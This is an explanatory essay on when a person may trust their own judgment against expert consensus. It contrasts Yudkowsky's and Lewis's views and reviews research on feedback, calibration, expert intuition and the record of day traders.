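# Trusting your own judgment against experts when you can, or cannot, test it quickly

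## What the testability rule says, and the dispute it comes from

People often disagree with the expert consensus, the view that most qualified specialists on a question share. Philosophers study such disagreement as part of social epistemology, which asks how people should form beliefs in light of what others believe. A common piece of advice outside philosophy, the testability rule, is that it is safer for people to depart from expert opinion when they can test their own view quickly and cheaply.

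Two examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on artificial intelligence and decision theory, illustrate the distinction the rule draws. Both come from *Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which is about when an outsider can expect to do better than established authorities.

Yudkowsky's wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. By 2014 she had tried the usual treatment, an hour a day in front of a small bright lamp. It had not worked, but a stay in sunny Chile had, and Yudkowsky concluded that she needed far more light than the lamp gave. He could find no published study of the idea, which a cautious person might have taken as a sign that doctors knew of a reason against it. He instead spent about $600 and hung 65 LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom. Her symptoms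 mostly went away in the winter of 2015, and partly in the winter of 2016, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. He says he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for other people, but anyone can try it at home and have a first answer within weeks.

The other example concerns monetary policy. In a draft paper, Yudkowsky had declined to use Japan to estimate how fast a developed economy grows, because he thought the Bank of Japan was creating far too little money. A friend whom he calls John asked how he claimed to know this. Japan had a shrinking, ageing population and heavy regulation, either of which could explain a slump. Macroeconomic data are thin and forecasts are poor. John had also watched Yudkowsky endorse contrarian claims that turned out badly wrong, including a theory of obesity. An outsider has almost no way to settle such a question, since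 nobody can run Japan's economy twice. Yudkowsky couldn't check his view by investing either because, as he points out, other traders also knew about the bad policy and the price of Japanese shares already reflected it.

### Two readings of "safer"

Under the testability rule, the light bulbs were a good case for trusting your own judgment and the Bank of Japan was a bad one. "Safer" can mean two things. On the warrant reading, testing gives the dissenter better grounds for the belief (warrant is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold). After a winter under the bulbs, Yudkowsky had a reason to think they helped his wife that he had lacked in the autumn. On the cost reading, testing limits the loss from a mistake. If the bulbs had failed, the couple would have lost $600 and some weeks.

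This report keeps the two separate because either can hold without the other. Before the bulbs went up, the idea was as likely to be right as it would have been if they had cost $60,000. A test can also be both informative and ruinous, as when a central bank tries out a theory on a whole country. Until the result comes in, only the cost reading favours the dissenter, and it only supports trying the idea. The dissenter has to wait for the result before believing it, unless they have already tested many judgments of the same kind.

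The warrant reading has an exact form. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, and Bayes's rule fixes how a credence should change when evidence arrives. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a credence of 0.2 that the bulbs will work, or odds of 1 to 4. A good winter has a probability of 0.8 if they work and 0.2 if they do not, since depressions sometimes lift for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a good winter raises the odds to 1 to 1 and the credence to 0.5. A second good winter would raise the credence to 0.8, provided that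 no other change in the patient's life explains both.

That calculation doesn't include the speed or price of a test. If a test would give much the same result whether or not the claim is true, it leaves the credence roughly unchanged, however soon the result comes. Expert opinion does have a place, because specialists' rejection of a claim is evidence against it and can set a newcomer's starting odds. Deference goes further. It means adopting the experts' view because it is theirs, whatever one's own assessment.

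### The Bank of Japan changes course

In 2013, less than a month after John's question, the Bank of Japan set out to double the money supply, under a new governor and strong pressure from the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe. Yudkowsky treats what followed as a test of his view, which critics of governments rarely get, and he thinks his side passed because real output, which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3%. Early reviewers agreed. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Inadequate Equilibria* says the Japanese economy instantly improved, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* also counts Japan as a case where the outsider was right.

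The economic data are less clear. Econbrowser's *Some Observations on the Efficacy of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, an economics blog's early look at the episode, put output in the third quarter of 2013 at 2.6% above its level a year before, and attributed a measurable part of that growth to government spending rather than the new money. Hausman and Wieland (2015) looked at a longer stretch and found annualised growth of 0.9% between the end of 2012 and the middle of 2015. That is roughly 2.3% over two and a half years, about what Yudkowsky reports for the first burst. They also found that the policy weakened the yen and raised share prices, but that its effects elsewhere were muted and inflation stayed well below the Bank's 2% target. Kumakura (2016), in *Japan's Monetary Policy Misadventure*, judged the whole decision misconceived, partly because a substantial share of the deflation it targeted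 was a statistical artefact. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, was the first to argue at length that Yudkowsky's account of the episode contained an error that undermined a key point of the book.

None of this shows that the old policy was sound. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that the Bank did too little to test the theory, since inflation never reached the target, but can then no longer claim that the theory passed a test. If the critics being right made a year of respectable growth, say, 1.25 times as likely as it would otherwise have been, a credence of 0.2 in their view should have risen to about 0.24.

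Yudkowsky raises another reason to discount the Japan case, on his opponents' behalf. Governments adopt few of the policies that any one outsider recommends, and those few tend to have eminent backers. Nobel laureates had also criticised Japan's monetary policy, and earlier Japanese governments had hinted that the Bank should print more. A reader commenting under the chapter gives an example with numbers. Suppose someone proposes 50 policies, governments adopt ten, and eight of these work. That record looks excellent, but 30 of the other proposals might have been stupid in ways obvious to any expert. So even a clean success in Japan would have been weak evidence about how well Yudkowsky judges when the experts are united against him. He answers that his argument never needed them to be united. He claims that a central bank can go badly wrong even when distinguished critics object and trillions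 of dollars are at stake, and that a careful amateur can tell which critics to believe.

### Strong modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty*, also from 2017, is a capable defence of the view Yudkowsky attacks. Epistemic modesty is the position that a person's credence should follow the balance of expert and peer opinion, with their own view counting as one voice. Lewis holds a strong form of it, applying it to virtually every question.

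His central argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees. They have argued at length over whether a tree is an oak, and each knows all the other's reasons, but they still disagree. Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows only their credences and that they are equally good judges. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 0.6. Over thousands of such trees, splitting the difference would give him a lower error than regularly siding with one of them. But Adam and Beatrice know everything that Oliver knows. Adam cannot explain why the shape of the leaves doesn't persuade Beatrice, and she cannot explain why he finds it so telling. He is as likely to be mistaken as she is, so they should both move to 0.6. If Adam then leans back towards 0.8 because of the leaves, he counts them twice, since he had already considered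 them in reaching 0.8.

More judges strengthen the case, because if their errors are independent and scatter evenly around the truth, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number. The average of ten guesses has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. When the others are better judges, a person should move most or all of the way to their view. Lewis compares the layman's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock, since the sundial adds effectively nothing once you have read the clock.

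Lewis concedes that plain averaging is not quite the right formula, and he borrows a counterexample from the software developer Hal Finney. Two coins have landed heads. You have seen one and a friend has seen the other, so each of you gives a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. Once you hear each other's number, you can both be certain that they are, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. But the average of the two reports is still 1/2. Symmetry works best when both people have the same evidence and differ only in how they weigh it.

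Lewis's everyday rule of thumb is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. He does not want everyone to stop thinking, because then nobody would find the experts' mistakes. So he distinguishes a credence "by my lights", which a person should work out and report, from a credence "all things considered", which takes account of what everybody else thinks. He also proposes a quick, cheap test for dissenters, which is to show the experts the new evidence. If the experts shift, the evidence was as strong as the dissenter thought, and if they hardly move, the dissenter should think less of it. A sceptic and a dissenter could even bet on the result, with the loser paying an expert to read the argument. The test measures whether the argument persuades experts, so it will give a quick but wrong answer where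 they share a blind spot.

Lewis and Yudkowsky barely disagree about the light bulbs. Lewis accepts that people have privileged access to what worked for them, and modesty governs credences, so a modest husband with a credence of 0.2 could have bought the bulbs on the cost reading alone. They disagree more about the Bank of Japan. Economists were divided on it, which by Lewis's rule of thumb should have left Yudkowsky with little confidence either way, but he was confident. Yudkowsky had relied on the economics blogger Scott Sumner for his view of Japan, and Lewis quotes Sumner against him. Sumner argues for his own theories in public, but he thinks that if he became dictator he ought to carry out the consensus policy, because he sees no objective reason to rank his view above that of Paul Krugman, a prominent economist with whom he disagrees.

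### Judging case by case

Yudkowsky would replace the general rule of deference by asking whether anyone would gain from correcting a given institution's mistakes. He adopts the short-term relative prices of heavily traded shares as his own beliefs, because anyone who spots an error there can make a fortune by correcting it. The governors of the Bank of Japan, by contrast, earned no bonus if the economy improved, and nobody else could set the money supply. This made a large mistake unsurprising but did not show that the bank had made one. To conclude that it had, he relied on the arguments and on the record of the bloggers making them, whose earlier predictions he had seen come true. In Aaronson's summary, dissent usually fails in open competition for something that everyone wants, but can succeed where bad incentives stop even well-informed insiders from acting on what they know.

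Yudkowsky objects that the symmetry argument makes people ignore what they know about themselves. People who are dreaming often believe they are awake. Suppose about a third of the people who think they are awake are asleep. If you could consider only your belief that you are awake, you should conclude that there is a one-in-three chance you are dreaming. But you can also see the room and remember the morning, and you may use that evidence. Yudkowsky thinks people may likewise use specific knowledge of how they reached a belief, even if many cranks would say that their methods were good too. Lewis can accept this principle and still doubt that most people assess their own methods accurately.

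Yudkowsky treats testing as the way to find out how far to trust yourself. Later in the book he advises readers not to assume that they can't do something when trying it would take little effort, and to put out a crude version at once instead of polishing it. He reports spending two months on a teaching script that failed on its first use. He also tells readers to bet real money. He once bet $25 at even odds against the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had predicted, when experiments had already ruled out 90% of the range where it might be. It was found in the remaining tenth, and he became much readier to believe physicists about such things. He wants people to update strongly on a single result of this kind, since one data point is far better than none and later ones can correct an overreaction. That is reasonable when the result is as clear as the Higgs discovery, but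 he also updated strongly on Japan's growth figures, which were much less clear.

Slate Star Codex found the book's guidance on when to trust oneself vague, and thought the book judged modesty by the wrong standard. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people outperforming him. The reviewer answers that modesty is meant to prevent blunders, which leaves no record of great achievements. His example is his father, who left every time-share presentation convinced but never bought a time-share, because he knew how such purchases usually end.

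Yudkowsky is enthusiastic about experiments, but he does not make the testability rule a requirement. He made up his mind about the Bank of Japan before anyone could check his view, and he maintains that a sophisticated reader could reasonably find a blogger's case against the Bank decisive without doubting themselves. The same chapter discusses his own field, AI alignment, the problem of designing AI systems whose goals stay safe as their abilities grow. Almost no academics worked on it before 2015. He does not think he should have inferred that there was nothing useful to do, though he could not have tested this quickly. On Lewis's principles, he could still have continued the work, but with a lower credence that he was right.

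## What makes feedback good enough to learn from

Feedback is information about whether a judgment was right, received after the judgment is made. The testability rule favours dissent where feedback is fast and checkable, meaning that it comes soon, takes little money or effort to get, allows repetition, and clearly shows whether the judgment was right. Feedback can have nearly all of these properties and still teach a person nothing.

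### Six properties in one phrase

Sometimes feedback lacks only speed. A forester who wants to know which of two strains of oak yields more timber can cheaply plant thousands of acorns in alternate rows of the same field and weigh the wood at the end. The test is excellent, but oaks grow so slowly that the forester will not live to see the result.

Feedback can be quick and clear but dangerous to get. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of research on when experts decide well, gives the example of wild mushrooms. Anyone who doubts that a mushroom is poisonous can eat it and soon find out. Societies know which mushrooms to avoid because many people tried them, and some died.

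Noise is variation in results that comes from chance. In poker, a player who makes the right call will often lose the hand anyway, so she can learn very little from one hand. But the stakes can be pennies and the next hand is minutes away, so she can play the thousands of hands it takes for good play to show. Other judgments can't be repeated. Someone who guesses what is inside a wrapped present can find out immediately, for free and with certainty, but only once. She learns whether she was right, but almost nothing about whether she is good at guessing.

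It also matters whether the result can be traced to the judgment. A man who takes a herbal tablet for every cold recovers within a week or so. His feedback is quick, easy to get and consistent, and he has had thirty years of it, but he would have recovered without the tablet. Lastly, the feedback has to bear on the claim in dispute. A weather forecaster who learns every evening whether it rained has about the best feedback of any professional, but feedback on forecasts for tomorrow helps little in judging a claim about what summers will be like in fifty years.

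Delay and cost determine whether anyone can get the evidence in time to use it. The other properties determine how much the evidence should change confidence in a claim. Repetition can make up for noise, because the likelihood ratios of independent results multiply. Twenty independent results that each favour a claim by a ratio of 1.2 together multiply its odds by about 38. Repetition doesn't help the man with the tablets, because each of his recoveries has a likelihood ratio of 1.

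### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Feedback can test a claim, and it can also train the person who makes it. A fire commander who orders a crew out of a building has to act on an untested judgment. If the order deserves trust, it is because of what the commander learned at earlier fires.

The best-known account of when such training works comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying people whose intuitions succeed. The fire commanders he studied usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. Daniel Kahneman had long studied intuitions that fail, starting with his own when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive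 value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are things a person can notice that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

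Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and listed the cues they had used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

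Either condition can fail without the other. Nobody can learn from public information which stocks will rise, however long they practise, because the price already reflects any valid cue. A burning building gives signs that it is about to collapse, but a commander may never have encountered a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding. An environment can be regular without being certain. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as regular because the better move reliably improves the odds of success, even if it often fails.

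They also warn that confidence is a poor guide to how good a judgment is. An intuition from long practice feels the same as one from a mental shortcut. Confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together, so a few weak facts that all point the same way can make someone very sure. People also don't always check their answers, even when checking is easy. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but about half the students at top American universities, and around 90% at somewhat less selective ones, answer 10 cents. They could find the mistake in a few seconds by adding up the prices, which would come to $1.20.

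Experts are most at risk of overconfidence when their skill covers only part of what people ask them. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well, with years of feedback to prove it, but unable to tell whether the firm's shares are underpriced. Short-term successes support the analyst's confidence, while feedback on long-term judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous. By contrast, weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer directly from their errors, typically refuse to give opinions outside their competence.

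Kahneman and Klein still disagree about cases in the middle. In an interview with McKinsey, Klein said that executives don't make big strategic decisions in highly regular environments, but that these decisions have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuition and then examine it. Kahneman was warier of intuition when a problem is close to unique.

These conditions apply to hunches, and someone who does not meet them may still have a good argument. In environments with weak regularities, simple statistical formulas often do better than experienced people, partly because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas beat professionals in 63 and lost to them in 8. Larrick and Feiler write that individuals can also learn from feedback that others have collected.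 A medical student does not have to discover by trial and error what the profession has learned from thousands of earlier patients.

So a dissenter without practice might still be right because of a calculation or somebody else's data. The two conditions don't apply to Yudkowsky's economic arguments against the Bank of Japan, but they do apply to his choice of which bloggers to believe. That choice is a skill of judgment, and he had far less feedback on it than a nurse gets.

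### Kind and wicked environments

Some feedback is worse than none because it makes a mistaken judgment look right. In the early twentieth century, a physician in New York was known for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed he could detect it from the tongue, so he felt one patient's tongue after another without washing his hands. The patients he predicted would fall ill did so because he was infecting them, but each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

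The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce a distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it links outcomes to the judgments they bear on. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more exact by comparing the setting in which a person learns something with the setting in which they use it. The environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

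Their example is a manager who hires people based on a test. If scores predict performance imperfectly, but in the same way for past and future applicants, the environment is still kind. It becomes wicked if the local university lowers its admission standards and the manager doesn't realise that the applicants have changed, or if the firm gives new recruits excellent mentors and the manager credits the test for how well they do. This is the difference between noise and untraceable results. Here too, more experience helps only with noise, so a manager with a biased sample can collect more of it for decades without getting closer to the truth.

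### The recruiter who sees only her own hires

Feedback probably misleads most often because people see outcomes only for the cases they selected. Einhorn and Hogarth's *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) examined this problem, asking how people become and stay confident in judgments that have little or no validity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruiter hires 50 of 100 applicants and 40 of them do well. She is pleased with her eye for talent, but she can't tell whether she chose well without knowing how many of the 50 people she rejected would also have done well.

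| Group | Would do well | Would do badly | Does she find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 she hired | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| The 50 she rejected, if her judgment is good | 10 | 40 | No |
| The 50 she rejected, if her judgment is worthless | 40 | 10 | No |
| The 50 she rejected, if her judgment is worse than chance | 48 | 2 | No |

Her record is the same in all three cases, so she can't tell from it which one applies, and another twenty years of hiring the same way won't help. If she knew that 80% of all applicants could do the job, she would see that she was doing no better than a lottery. But she can't learn that figure from her hires.

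Mentoring can make her judgment look even better than it is. Suppose her judgment is worthless and only 30 of the 50 people she hired would have succeeded without help. If mentoring helps another ten succeed, she again sees 40 successes.

She could get better feedback by hiring a few of the people she would have rejected. Suppose she picks five of them at random and four do well. That result is about a hundred times as likely if her judgment is worthless as if it is good. She would learn more from those five hires than from a career of following her instincts, although most employers would find it odd to pay for them.

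The same gap appears wherever a decision determines what the decision-maker gets to see. Ghaffarzadegan's *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* models it with college admissions, where the college never finds out how the students it rejected would have done. Shopkeepers who sell out of a product know that demand exceeded their stock but not by how much. Larrick and Feiler describe experiments in which people in this position kept underestimating demand, even with training and a financial incentive to get it right. Similarly, someone who drops a new method after one failure will never find out whether the failure was bad luck.

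People seldom look for evidence of their mistakes, even when it is available. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, connect this to a general tendency to notice what happened and ignore what didn't, and report that training had mostly failed to correct it. A dissenter who tests only the ideas they already like is in much the same position as the recruiter.

### Weather forecasters and physicians

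Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied different kinds of tasks. Those who studied physicists and chess players found impressive skill, while those who studied clinical psychologists found little. He lists livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists.

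On his account, experts tend to do well when they judge things that don't change while they examine them, when the problem is predictable and recurs, when they can break it into parts, and when they get feedback. They tend to do badly when they judge human behaviour, when each case is different, and when feedback is missing. These features usually occur together. Grain, for example, is easier than people both to predict and to check afterwards, so we can't tell from the lists alone how much of an expert's success is due to feedback.

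One way to compare experts is by their calibration, or how well the probabilities they give match how often things happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Most people are badly calibrated. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% confident are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception. When Murphy and Winkler studied them in the 1970s, it rained on 90% of the occasions when they had forecast a 90% chance of rain. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses come close to this too.

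In a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, physicians greatly overestimated the probability that patients with a cough had pneumonia. When they put the probability at nearly 90%, chest X-rays showed the disease in no more than about one patient in five.

Feedback is plausibly part of the explanation. A forecaster makes a numerical prediction every day and knows within 24 hours whether it rained. Physicians seldom put a number on a diagnosis, and in ordinary practice they don't X-ray every patient with a cough, so, like the recruiter, they see only a selected set of outcomes. But the two jobs also differ in other ways. Missing pneumonia is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, which may have led some of the physicians to inflate their estimates.

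Weather forecasters also benefit from the predictability of some kinds of weather. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reports that temperature and rain forecasts were highly accurate, about as good as those of a statistical formula. Differences between tasks were much greater than those between forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent indicator of forecast accuracy. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters are less successful with hail than with rain and temperature.

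Low predictability doesn't entirely excuse the physicians, however. It limits how informative a forecast can be, but a person facing a very unpredictable question can still be well calibrated by giving modest probabilities. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and says "30%" every day, is perfectly calibrated, though the forecast doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Judging how confident to be is a separate skill from knowing the answer, and feedback can teach it even when the answer can't be known.

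### Political experts, and feedback that fails to teach

Long-range political forecasting fails on both predictability and feedback. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, collected forecasts from 284 experts over many years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. Larrick and Feiler call political pundits marginally better than novices.

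Kahneman and Klein blame the environment for political experts' poor long-term forecasts, and conclude that the task is impossible. If the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, they argue, the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody could have predicted. Their conclusion seems too strong, because Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily forecast better than those who saw everything through one big theory. If the task were impossible, no style of thinking should have helped. Political experts also get feedback that is easy to explain away, since someone whose prediction fails can say that it nearly came true or will come true later.

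More recent experiments have tested whether good feedback is enough to correct a mistaken way of thinking. Hogarth and Soyer (2011) gave people probability problems that most get wrong and let them watch simulated outcomes one after another. The participants' answers became quite accurate. This supports Hogarth's advice to create kind environments instead of lecturing people about their biases.

In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) studied base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 in 100 patients with a cough have pneumonia, and that a certain set of symptoms is ten times as common among those who have it as among those who don't. A patient with these symptoms has about a 24% chance of having pneumonia, but someone who forgets how rare the disease is and starts from even odds will say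 91%. Participants received feedback that was informative about the best way to answer, but many kept answering badly.

Kahneman and Klein argue that people with enough talent will eventually develop skill if the environment offers valid cues and good feedback. In laboratory studies, at least, this can take longer than the experiment lasts. Feedback helps only people who are ready to conclude from it that they are thinking about the problem the wrong way. That may be especially hard for a dissenter who has already explained why everyone else is mistaken.

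## Markets: fast results, and experts trained by the same results

Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree about much else, but both think an outsider should be least willing to dispute the short-term price of a heavily traded share. They think this even though outsiders can easily test their judgment in the stock market. Anyone who thinks a share is overpriced can act on that view within minutes, for a small sum, and check the price every day afterwards.

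Lewis opens his essay with a mother who plans to take up day trading, buying and selling the same shares within a day. She is sure that Google is heading for a crash, so tomorrow she will short it by borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less before she has to return them. Lewis would leave aside whether Google is overpriced and ask her who is likely to be on the other side of the trade, probably a hedge fund with better information and more computers. He would also point out that people who try this rarely make much money, that the internet is full of winners because nobody hears about those who went bust, and that the whole family thinks it is a bad idea.

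In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky describes the professionals you trade against in financial markets. Firms offer physics PhDs millions of dollars to become traders, and pay them far more if they beat a benchmark. These traders have huge computing clusters and decades of data, and they soon learn whether they have succeeded. By his estimate, someone who spots a systematic 1% error in prices can make a billion dollars by trading on it, and nobody can veto the trade. He says neither he nor his readers can predict a 5% move in Microsoft shares over the next two months. If your uncle tripled his money last year and credits his skill, Yudkowsky would attribute the gain to luck, or to a strategy with a hidden risk that hasn't yet caused losses.

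Economists call a market efficient when its prices already reflect the available information, so that nobody can use that information to earn more than a fair reward for the risk they take. Suppose a share trades at $100 and new sales figures suggest it is worth $105. Anyone who notices can profit by buying, and their purchases push the price up until little profit is left. A few well-funded traders who notice the figures are enough, even if most traders aren't wise. A market can't be perfectly efficient, because then nobody would earn anything by looking for errors. Yudkowsky expects just enough error to remain for competent professionals to earn what they could elsewhere.

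His claim is also limited to the prices of large companies' shares relative to one another over the next few months. It doesn't cover whether the whole market is too high or what a rarely traded asset is worth.

### Why fast feedback can count against the dissenter

The case of the mother and the hedge fund suggests a general argument against the testability rule:

1. In a heavily traded market, anyone who acts on a judgment soon sees a result.
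2. Professionals see the same kind of results in far greater numbers, and those results either improve their judgment or drive out the people who judge badly.
3. The professionals' trades put what they know into the price.
4. So an outsider who thinks the price is wrong disagrees with people who have had much more feedback.
5. Other things being equal, the more good feedback the experts have had, the less likely it is that someone who disagrees with them is right.

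If all this holds, the feedback that would quickly correct a mistaken dissenter also makes the dissenter more likely to be mistaken. In the light-bulb calculation, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised a credence from 20% to 50%. Suppose an outsider's argument against a price is just as strong, but the price is badly wrong in only one such case in a hundred. The argument then raises the credence that the price is badly wrong from 1% to about 4%.

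Someone who works for a company may know that its new product doesn't work before any hedge fund does, though the law usually forbids trading on that knowledge. But most people who dispute a price have only public information, and they tend to justify themselves by finding fault with the experts. Lewis responds by asking how the critic is better. Showing that the experts have a poor record doesn't help a critic whose own record is no better, and neither does accusing them of a bias that the critic probably shares.

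The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that people who get quick results learn from them.

### Sixteen years to tell skill from luck

A skilled fund manager might beat the market by an average of 3 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation (volatility) of 6 points. The ratio of her excess return to its volatility is then 0.5. If her results follow a bell curve, she will still lose to the market in about three years out of ten.

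To judge whether her record is more than luck, a statistician would compute its t-statistic, the average result divided by the uncertainty in that average. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so for a typical record:

t = 3 ÷ (6 ÷ √years) = 0.5 × √years

Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of about 2, which a manager without any skill would reach by luck about 2% of the time. A skilled manager whose expected t-statistic is 0.5 after one year can expect 1 after four years and 2 after sixteen. Even after sixteen years, half of equally skilled managers would be below 2.

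Checking her results more often won't speed this up, because daily prices carry no more information about her average excess return than less frequent ones. With 250 trading days in a year, the daily ratio of her excess return to its volatility is only about 0.03, so she would still need 4,000 days, or sixteen years, to reach a t-statistic of 2.

A sceptic could demand even more evidence. Suppose one manager in a hundred has this much skill and the rest have none. A t-statistic of 2 after sixteen years is about seven times as likely from a skilled manager as from an unskilled one. Someone who knew only this record should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that she is skilled from 1% to about 7%.

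This weakens the idea that results train the professionals. If sixteen years of results give so little evidence of one manager's skill, her employer can't easily tell whether she is good or lucky, and she can't learn much from them either. As the previous section described, Kahneman and Klein doubt that anyone can develop an intuition for which shares will rise.

But a professional firm can run many strategies at once. If it runs sixteen like hers, and their results are independent, the combined ratio is 0.5 × √16, or 2, and the firm can expect a t-statistic of 2 after a single year. It can also test an idea on decades of past prices before risking any money. The mother with one opinion about Google learns much more slowly than the firm, even though she watches the same price.

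The price can also become more accurate without anybody learning. People who keep betting on errors lose money and have less to bet with, while those who are right have more. The argument therefore doesn't require professionals to acquire good judgment, as long as the people who correct errors have enough money to move the price. This version is more plausible, but it supports trusting the price rather than the traders.

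### What outsiders earn

If outsiders are at a disadvantage, they should earn less than the market. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined 66,465 American households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown over six years to about $26,900 in the market and about $19,100 for the most active traders.

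Most of this shortfall came from trading costs, so the study alone doesn't show that these households judged shares badly. Someone who picked shares at random and paid the same fees would also have fallen behind. But earlier work on investors at an American discount broker found that the shares they bought later did worse than the ones they sold, even before fees.

The best evidence comes from Taiwan, where researchers obtained a record of every trade on the stock exchange from 1992 to 2006, with each trader's identity. In *The cross-section of speculator skill*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014) used these records to study day traders. Around 450,000 people did some day trading in an average year. Among the 277,000 who traded more than about $20,000 worth of shares, roughly 20% beat the market in a given year after fees and taxes.

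That would leave about 55,000 people each year with good reason to be pleased with their results. To find out how many were skilled, the researchers ranked traders by one year's results and tracked their performance the next year. Only the top 4,000 or so, fewer than 1% of all day traders, went on to earn reliable profits after costs. The best 500 earned 0.38% a day after costs, or $38 on every $10,000 traded. Traders with a losing record lost 0.29% a day.

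So some outsiders do beat the price, which shows that the Taiwanese market was not fully efficient. They tended to concentrate on a few shares, and did especially well with hard-to-value shares and around earnings announcements. Barber and colleagues suggest that these traders had private information or reacted faster to public news. This fits the exception for people who know something the professionals don't.

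The study also qualifies the sixteen-year calculation, because a year was long enough to identify the best day traders. Day traders make many separate bets, and most of the profit from an informed trade comes soon after it. An investor who holds a few shares for years gets far less evidence about their skill from the same daily prices. Day traders get more evidence, but it usually shows that they should stop.

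Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, in *Day trading for a living?*, found much the same in Brazil. They studied everyone who began day trading stock futures there between 2013 and 2015 and kept at it for at least 300 days. (A futures contract fixes a price now for a later trade, and these let people bet on share prices.) Of these traders, 97% lost money, and only 0.4% earned more than a bank teller, who made $54 a day.

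The most successful trader earned an average of $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, that gives a t-statistic of about 2.1. If every trader had an expected profit of zero, about one in fifty would do that well by luck, so even the best record in the group is weak evidence of skill.

### Whether losing traders stop

Some economists have defended losing traders with an argument close to the testability rule. They say the losses are a reasonable price for people to learn whether they have a talent for trading. In their account, most people lose a little and leave, while the talented few make enough to justify the experiment.

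Barber, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested this account on the Taiwanese records in *Learning Fast or Slow* and found some learning. More than three quarters of day traders quit within two years, and those with heavy losses quit sooner. At any given time, a trader losing a little over a quarter of a percent a day was 6% more likely to quit than one breaking even, and a trader losing nearly 0.9% a day was 72% more likely.

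But the experiment would be worthwhile only if day traders as a whole made money, and they didn't. On average they lost 0.07% a day before costs and 0.24% after, and they lost money after costs in all fifteen years. The loss before costs matters to the argument about the price because someone picking shares at random would break even, apart from the small gap between buying and selling prices. These traders did worse, which suggests that the people they traded with knew more than they did.

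Feedback also had surprisingly little effect on whether the traders who had received the most of it kept trading. Among people who had already day traded on at least 50 days, 96.4% of those with past profits and 95.3% of those with past losses traded again in the next twelve months. One group of past losers, who had traded on more than 80 days in the previous year, collectively made money on only 920 of 3,728 days. *Learning, Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, attributes 74% of day trading by value to people with a history of losses.

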